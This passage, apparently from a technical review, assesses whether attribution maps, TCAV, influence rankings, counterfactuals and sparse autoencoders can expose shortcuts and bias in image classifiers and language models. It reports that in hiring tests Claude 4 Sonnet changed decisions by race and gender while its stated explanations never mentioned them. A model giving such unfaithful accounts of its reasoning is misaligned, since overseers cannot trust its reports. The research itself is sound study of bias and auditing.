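Unlike a probe's accuracy, this sensitivity depends on whether the network uses the concept. In the earlier two-number example, $a$ represents the hospital's mark and the disease score is $3b$. The mark's vector is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 3), so the sensitivity is 0. If the score were $2a + b$, the sensitivity would be 2.

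A noisy vector gives a misleading sensitivity. Delzer and Bender mostly got better results with a different vector, the covariance between the representation and the concept label divided by the label's variance. For a yes-or-no concept, this equals the average representation of images with the concept minus the average for images without it. They calculated it from images of a single class so that the vector wouldn't mix the mark with the disease.

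A third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how the loss on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ counted for slightly more in training:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the training loss. In the knee example, if the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the tag's weight is the error times the tag's value, which is zero for a test image without a tag. If $H$ also has no term linking the two weights, the gradient for the tag's weight doesn't contribute to the ranking for that image.

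### The horse and the source tag

Explanations have nevertheless exposed shortcuts that nobody was looking for. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. It studies a deep neural network and a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. Both scored very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs.

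Their attribution method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to the sum in neuron $j$, a simple version gives it

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

This continues down to the pixels, and the total stays the same at every layer.

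For some horse photographs, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and the tags were distinctive of that class. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse images, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's score hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

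Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically, a method they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It measures how similar each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is, for example with

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The method treats the maps as points in a network of similarities and looks for tightly connected clusters. The horse maps formed four. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the source tag, in upright and in wide photographs.

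The clusters also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the software had padded the edges of non-square photographs. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

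The padding case is good evidence that attribution maps can help find an unsuspected factor. This worked because the analysis covered many images, including some with the telltale borders, which a small sample might have missed. If a fifth of a class's images have a tag, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged image. If only 1% have the tag, the chance is about 10%.

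### Checking maps against random networks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending much on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should give different maps in both comparisons.

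Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it passes back through each ReLU neuron, failed. Its maps of a bird barely changed even when every weight in the network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

The signs of the integrated gradients scores changed almost immediately, and the scores' rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. But the bird's outline was still recognizable after several stages of randomization, partly because the formula multiplies by $x_i - \bar x_i$, which copies the image's own structure into the map. Someone judging by eye could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

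*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the checks reveal about a method. In a photograph of one bird, a faithful map and an edge detector would both highlight the bird, so the paper uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random networks. The results of the original checks therefore depend on the images as well as the method. If a method passes either version, its maps respond to the network, but an auditor may still not recognize a shortcut in them.

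### Planting a shortcut

To test that directly, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such networks for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognizing ten breeds of dog. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on hand X-rays in the pre-puberty class.

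They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. For a signal that goes with class $j$, the spurious score is

$$P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the signal added} \mid \text{prediction was not } j \text{ without it})$$

If adding the tag changes 90 out of 100 such predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They trained five networks of each kind and averaged the results.

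Three measures compare the explanations:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares spurious and normal networks' maps of the same image without the signal. High is bad, because the auditor would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. High is again bad, because a normal network's map could make it look as if it used the signal.

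For attribution maps, all three use the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the hospital tag were:

| Measure | Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Hand | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
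| | Knee | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Hand | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Knee | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | Dogs | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Hand | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Knee | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | Dogs | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The maps did fairly well at highlighting a visible tag that the network used, but they did badly with the blurred background, where the known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.35.

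The maps also highlighted tags that the network ignored. For tagged images, normal networks' maps had similarities of 0.41 to 0.81 with the ideal map for a spurious network. When the plain gradient was used on dog images, the normal networks' maps were closer to that ideal than the spurious networks' maps were (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network by removing the tag, but it doesn't prove that the network uses it.

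TCAV distinguished the spurious networks from normal ones when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they tested the blur. When they used only ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist and other parts of the hand that radiologists examine, they found no statistically significant difference between spurious and normal networks for any signal.

Influence rankings worked for all three signals when the test image contained the signal, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. But the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class, a common measure of ranking quality, also rose, so an auditor who used that measure could end up trusting the spurious network more. The rankings were also approximate, because the researchers calculated them from a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs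 had a correlation of 0.87.

### How much the similarity scores prove

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Guided Backprop's cause-for-concern scores of 0.64 to 0.75 support this, but the other three methods' scores are between 0.32 and 0.42. On the researchers' own scale, seven of those three methods' nine scores indicate weak similarity and the other two are just above that range, so the spurious networks' maps of ordinary images looked quite different from the normal networks' maps.

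This difference may not help an auditor in practice, because she usually has no normal version of the network to compare it with and so can't tell that its maps are unusual. The difference might also have little to do with the tag, since two normal networks trained from different random seeds could produce dissimilar maps. The auditor's lack of a comparison is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the three methods than their scores are.

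The clinical concepts gave no clear warning in the TCAV experiment. But finding no significant difference between two sets of scores does not show that they are the same, particularly when the comparison covers only a few concepts.

### The study with 200 people

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew beforehand that the models might rely on spurious signals and the other didn't. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. These were the median ratings:

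| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, unwarned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Unwarned participants did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the explanations. Warned participants rejected it only with TCAV.

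All three explanations still lowered unwarned participants' median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the predictions-only group were statistically significant. Participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations still gave the normal model a median rating of 4, so they were not simply more suspicious of every model. Influential images may have made participants more suspicious in general, since both models got a 3. A neutral rating of 3 would probably not stop a company from releasing a model, but it could lead someone to investigate further.

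A one-point difference on this scale is also small. Participants who were warned and saw only predictions gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the normal one, so the ratings reflect more than whether participants detected shortcuts.

In a more recent user study, described in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked the spurious concepts in image classifiers. The instructions told them that the models had learned shortcuts and gave the example of a wolf classifier that relied on snow, so the study tested only users who had been warned. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 people recruited online judged how well generated pictures matched what a classifier attended to, which is easier than noticing an unexpected shortcut unaided. For one classifier's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled.

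*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. They predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. An auditor who can't tell whether an explanation is faithful could therefore be worse off using it.

### Information that people can't see

Maps may contain evidence of a shortcut that a person can't recognize. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a direct reply to the planted-signal experiment. They replaced the human auditor with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious or a clean network. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score. If explanations from the two kinds of network had the same distribution, no classifier could do better than 50%.

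For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognize simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. The hardest test used images that didn't contain the signal and didn't belong to the class associated with it. With integrated gradients, the classifier was 98% to 100% accurate on these images in a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, and 59% to 69% accurate in a dataset of flat ones. People looking at the maps for the three-dimensional shapes would have seen no obvious sign of a shortcut.

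Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the earlier measures. They made artificial maps that either highlighted exactly the right region or consisted of pure noise. The known-signal measure scored the ideal maps at 1.000 and the noise at 0.965, while their own measure scored them at 82% and 51%. SSIM values evidently depend heavily on the type of image, so the scale of weak, moderate and high similarity may not hold across datasets.

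The reply shows that the maps contain information about shortcuts, but not that an auditor could use this information to find an unknown shortcut. Training the classifier required 140 networks already labelled as spurious or clean, all with the same signal. A hospital that could make such a collection would already know about the tag. The experiment did not test whether a classifier trained on squares could detect stripes, and its images were much simpler than X-rays. Several of the researchers worked at Tenyks, a company.

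### Clustering put to the test

Grouping many maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, doesn't require a labelled collection of networks. Delzer and Bender tested how reliably this grouping works. They trained classifiers on five image collections, each with a strong spurious feature, and used SpRAy to sort the images by the value of that feature. Most versions of the data had 1,000 images, with only 10 in each of the smallest groups.

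| Task | Spurious feature | Could SpRAy sort the images? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | Yes, almost perfectly |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | Poorly in one version, not at all in the other |
| Blond hair | Gender | No |
| Cancer in tissue images | Hospital's color cast | Partly |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | Partly |

In the usable version of the smiling data, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have contained 10, and only 6 of them belonged there. Fully automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to plot the maps in many ways and draw the clusters by hand. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

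Two of the failures are more encouraging for finding unknown factors. In the tissue images, the clusters picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures from one hospital and appeared in only one class. In the hair-color data, they often separated images by background color. Delzer and Bender had planted neither feature and treated both as distractions. An auditor might want to know about them, but would still need to change the bar or background to test whether the network relied on it.

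A newer method applies the same idea to sound. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) look for sounds that recur in the moments that explanations mark as important for a class, and a person then checks the resulting list. They report that the method reliably exposed learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause, in tests on recordings selected to contain or lack such correlations. Laughter is easy to name once someone hears it, unlike a slight blur.

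### Explanations that change the image

Delzer and Bender also tested explanations that show a changed image instead of a map. A counterfactual explainer makes the smallest realistic edit to an image that changes the network's answer. If the edit darkens the watermark but leaves the mouth the same, and the network now outputs "smiling", the network is using the watermark as a shortcut. The auditor doesn't have to name the watermark beforehand, and the original image doesn't need to have a dark one.

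Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses these images to correct the network. An expert looks at each altered image and decides whether the true answer has changed. If it hasn't, the image goes into the training data with its original label, and the network trains again. The study compared this with last-layer retraining and group DRO. The figures are accuracies averaged over the groups, with the true group labels available to the methods that need them:

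| Task | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Cancer | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

In the data for the squares, smiling and hair rows, the spurious feature nearly always matched the label in both classes. In the data for the cancer row, it did so in only one class, and CFKD did not change the average. CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine versions of the data.

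The comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend held-out images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, only 32 in most cases. The networks usually classified all of these correctly already. The validation sets generally had just two images from each of the smallest groups, so choosing the best version of any method was partly luck. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The "expert" in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, so the results don't show how often a person would notice that only the watermark had changed.

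## Finding and removing bias in internal features

Engineers can correct a network by retraining it on counterfactual images. They can also leave the weights alone and change the network's representations while it runs. To do this, they first have to locate the unwanted feature in a representation, and a common method uses only averages.

### The direction between two groups

Suppose an auditor wants to locate gender in a language model that screens job applications. She runs two sets of applications through the model, one with women's names and one with men's, and averages the representations at one layer. If the two averages are $r_+$ and $r_-$, the difference-of-means direction is

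$$u = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\|r_+ - r_-\|}$$

The reading of a representation $v$ along this direction is $u \cdot v$. Other differences between applications mostly cancel out in the averages if the two sets are alike in everything but gender. If most of the women in the sample were nurses, the direction would mix gender with nursing.

She can then delete the direction, as in the probing experiments, so that every application has a reading of 0. Or she can move every application to the midpoint between the two groups:

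$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u \cdot r_+ + u \cdot r_-\right), \qquad v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u$$

If the women's average reading is 1.0 and the men's is −0.6, the midpoint is 0.2. An application with a reading of 1.4 shifts by −1.2 and one with a reading of −1.0 shifts by 1.2, so both end up at 0.2.

Both edits remove every difference along the direction, but deletion can push representations much further from the values that later layers normally receive. If the group averages were 11.0 and 9.4, the midpoint edit would move a typical application by 0.8, while deletion would move it by about 10. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried deletion in early trials. It worked for two models but left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large, so Karvonen and Marks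 switched to the midpoint edit.

### Hiring with realistic instructions

Karvonen and Marks studied eight language models from 2024 and 2025. Four were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four had public weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B). Each model read real resumes from information technology workers and decided whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns on a resume, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and compared the interview rates.

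Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fair hiring. These instructions seemed to work with short, simple prompts, where the gaps were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

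The gaps came back and reached 12 points. With Meta's company description, Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11, and three of the commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description. A description of Palantir, with a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction.

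Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap for Meta, but adding the top-10% requirement brought it back. The explanations did not reveal the cause. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

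Removing names would not have solved the problem either. In another test, the researchers anonymized the resumes and added membership in a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students. The models with public weights favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were inferring race.

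### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions using a separate set of short, artificial scenarios, in which names or explicit statements indicated each person's race and gender. They then applied the midpoint edit at every layer and token of the four public models. The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests, and usually below 1.

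The edit also reduced the college gap, although the directions came from scenarios that didn't involve colleges. This result is their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college's name. It also suggests that the directions capture something more general than a list of typical names.

To measure the cost, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They also recorded the share of candidates that each model accepted in the realistic setting:

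| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias. This is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points after the edit. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise the average acceptance rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add about 6 more. The edit therefore probably made this model more lenient in general. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

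The researchers chose race and gender in advance and had labeled examples of both, so the study shows that engineers can remove a known factor. The edits were not designed to find or remove other preferences the models might have had, such as one for candidates from a particular region. The study also covers only two racial groups and two genders.

### What an edit can miss or damage

Equal averages don't guarantee that two groups are indistinguishable. Suppose that two numbers in a representation, $p$ and $q$, are each 1 or −1. In group A they always have the same sign, and in group B they always have opposite signs:

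| Group | Possible values of $(p, q)$ | Average | $\lvert p+q \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| B | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

If each value is equally common within its group, the two groups have the same average, so there is no difference-of-means direction to delete. A later layer can still identify the group every time by computing $|p+q|$ with two ReLU neurons, as in the exclusive-or problem. Karvonen and Marks accordingly describe such edits as removing only the linear part of a bias.

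Their version can also leave some of the linear part. Before rescaling the difference to length 1, they divide each of its numbers by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation. This reduced the harm to Gemma-3, but the result no longer points exactly from one average to the other. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the direction becomes (0.89, 0.45), and the averages still differ by (−0.2, 0.4) after the edit. When the edit is repeated at every layer, later edits may remove what is left.

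An edit can also damage information that the model needs. Because of superposition, the gender direction will overlap with others. Suppose its overlap with the direction for "has managed a team" is 0.3. Changing one candidate's gender reading by −1.2 then changes their management reading by −0.36, and changing another candidate's by 1.2 changes theirs by 0.36. Later layers would then receive different management readings for two equally experienced managers.

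Some of the knowledge along the direction may also be legitimate to use. A model that helps doctors has to take sex into account when it considers pregnancy or prostate cancer. Karvonen and Marks aim only to remove bias from hiring decisions, and do not claim to erase everything the models have learned about race and gender.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find factors that nobody has named, an auditor needs directions that don't come from labeled groups. Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries of directions from unlabeled activations. Given a representation $h$, the autoencoder computes an activation $z_j$ for each dictionary item, then tries to rebuild $h$ from the items' directions $d_j$:

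$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + c), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b$$

Here $W$, $c$ and $b$ are learned weights and constants, and each direction usually has length 1. Training minimizes the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt representation. The second penalizes large activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

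Suppose $h$ is (3, 4) and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The items (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild $h$ exactly with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. A single item with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 0.5. The loss therefore favors an item for the combination if the combination occurs often enough to justify including it in the dictionary. This can be a problem for an auditor, because if the first number in $h$ indicates a hospital's mark and the second a cloudy lung, the single item merges a spurious feature with a core one.

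Once the auditor has a dictionary, she can rank its items by their effect on the output and look up the inputs that activate each one most strongly. She still has to recognize what those inputs have in common, but she doesn't have to think of it beforehand.

### Professors and nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this approach to remove a spurious feature from a classifier. They trained the classifier on short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset to distinguish professors from nurses, using representations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

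The SHIFT method starts by estimating how much setting each dictionary item's activation to zero would change the loss. The simplest estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient. If an item's activation is 2 and the loss rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, setting the activation to zero should lower the loss by about 0.6. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten points, as integrated gradients does.

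This gave them 67 influential items. For each item, they inspected the passages that activated it most strongly and the words that became more or less likely when they deleted it. They judged 55 of the items irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original data with those items still set to zero.

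| Method | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 items chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

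The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male, so 50% is ideal. The first two columns imply that the original classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, these figures were about 93% and 85%.

Choosing items by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender accuracy. Neurons could not replace the dictionary because the researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons.

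Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. But they had built the training data to make gender the spurious feature, so this experiment didn't test whether someone without that knowledge would have made the same judgements. Marks later wrote in an online discussion that he was not sure the experiment showed interpretability was useful for discovering a spurious correlation. He thought the main achievement was removing a known spurious signal without labeled data that separates the signal from the right answer. This is an advantage over last-layer retraining, which needs balanced groups.

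The task was also easier than it first seemed, because a simpler method, deleting gendered words such as "she" from the text, does well on it too. Marks accepts that this makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. Engineers can't remove a hospital's color cast or a camera's trace from images by deleting a few words.

Later papers repeated the task with other tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialized for rare concepts and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. It chose items by their measured effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, so the result depends on having gender labels. Its figures for an ordinary autoencoder match those Marks and colleagues got by choosing items with human judgement, so the improvement may come partly from the different selection method. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*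 (2026) replaced the search for influential items with a sparse linear classifier, which matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy with fewer items and much less computing time.

### Comparisons with plain probes

If a dictionary separates a network's features well, a probe trained on a few of its items should be less likely to pick up irrelevant signals than one trained on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly on the model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the items whose average activations differed most between the yes and no examples and trained a linear probe on those items.

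One study compared two imaginary engineers. The first could choose from five ordinary methods, including a linear probe on the raw activations. The second could also choose a probe built from dictionary items. For each task, both used whichever of their methods did best on validation data. The second engineer chose the dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but had a slightly lower average test score than the first. The dictionary probe also gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong.

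It did worse than plain probes when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single item described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The item didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Similarly, an auditor who deleted an item labeled "female" could remove gender from English applications but leave it in French ones.

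Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing dictionary items that seemed spurious. In three tasks where dictionary probes had generalized badly, they started with eight items, used a language model to judge the relevance of each item's description, and deleted the least relevant items. The AUC on the changed data rose by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third seemed to need all eight items. These gains were much smaller than the original drop in performance, so spurious items were not the main problem.

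Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Probes on dictionary items did worse than ordinary linear probes. The team decided to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published that December, Nanda (2025) described the team's wider move toward methods that researchers can test on practical tasks. He cited work at Anthropic in which adding a direction to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

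Marks objected that these comparisons don't test whether the dictionaries are good. Even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce better probes, because a mixture of many features could be the best way to detect something like harmful intent. He thinks a fairer test is to let people read the items and decide which to keep, as in SHIFT. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves less evidence in favor of dictionaries. A member of the DeepMind team replied that most of the good applications so far were in discovery and generating hypotheses, which an auditor looking for an unknown bias also needs.

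### A period at the end of the text

The clearest of these discoveries came from one of the 113 tasks, in which a probe had to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single dictionary item could do this with an AUC of 0.82, and that it activated mostly on periods and other punctuation. When they checked the last character of each text, ChatGPT's usually ended in a period, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

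Nobody had planted this feature or set out to find it. The dictionary item gave the researchers a specific suspicion, which they confirmed by counting characters in the data.

But an ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery. The researchers ran a linear probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They got the idea for this check from the dictionary, so it doesn't show that anyone would have thought of it otherwise. Dictionaries also have practical advantages, because public websites already offer descriptions and examples for many items, and a dictionary can separate factors that a single probe would combine.

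The DeepMind team's dictionary probes similarly exposed spurious correlations quickly in its own data on harmful requests. The team removed these correlations and thinks it could plausibly have found them by other means, given more time. Both discoveries were flaws in datasets, and neither showed that a model already in use was making biased decisions because of an unsuspected factor.

Other features in the same study show how much checking this kind of search requires. One that responds to strings of numbers could partly identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency (AUC 0.78), for no obvious reason. Another identified Italian places and people almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who read only the descriptions would have missed it.

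Karvonen and Marks tried to use dictionaries to predict which models would become biased. In models that seemed fair in simple tests, they looked for items related to race and gender among those that most influenced the hiring decision. Models with more of these items tended to have larger gaps in the realistic tests. They treat this as only suggestive, since they had few models and many possible ways to run the analysis. They also tried to predict which instructions against bias would fail, but the results were inconsistent.

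### Tests against random baselines

Researchers can't check a dictionary against a list of a real model's true features, because no such list exists. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active at a time. The most common appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, matching the number of dictionary items and the average number active to those of the true features.

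All four types rebuilt the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the others recovered almost none. A rare feature, such as a mark on a few X-rays, would therefore be among the most likely to be missing from a dictionary.

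The same researchers then tested autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, against versions in which they had prevented part of the learning. One version kept the items' directions at their random starting values. Another let the directions move only a limited distance from those values, and a third fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each item. These are the scores they highlight, where higher is better:

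| Test | Restricted versions | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of item descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A dictionary can therefore do well on the standard tests without having learned its directions freely. The restricted versions still learned a lot, however, so this result doesn't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless. In the second version, each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its starting point. A direction that moves that far can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

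The 2025 paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained ordinary autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. The resulting features often got description scores similar to those for trained models. A feature with a clear meaning may therefore reflect a pattern in the text that even an untrained network passes on.

Barez and colleagues list other known problems with dictionaries. Some items never become active, some duplicate others, and training with a different random seed can produce a different set. In feature absorption, a general item fails to respond to some relevant inputs because a more specific item responds instead. For example, an item for women might not respond to "actress", so deleting it would leave some gender information in place.

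### Signs of bias in vision networks

Researchers have also looked for general signs of biased training inside image networks, without trying to name individual features. Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026), in *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, compared three places to look for these signs. They trained and evaluated more than 127,000 networks with different kinds and amounts of bias. Some classified gender in 72,000 face images, and others recognized handwritten digits whose colors were related to the digit.

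Their first method, SpaceBias, uses the representation just before the final classification. It describes how each image relates to its neighbors in that space and tests whether the results have the same distribution in each group. The test statistic is the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_t |F_A(t) - F_B(t)|$$

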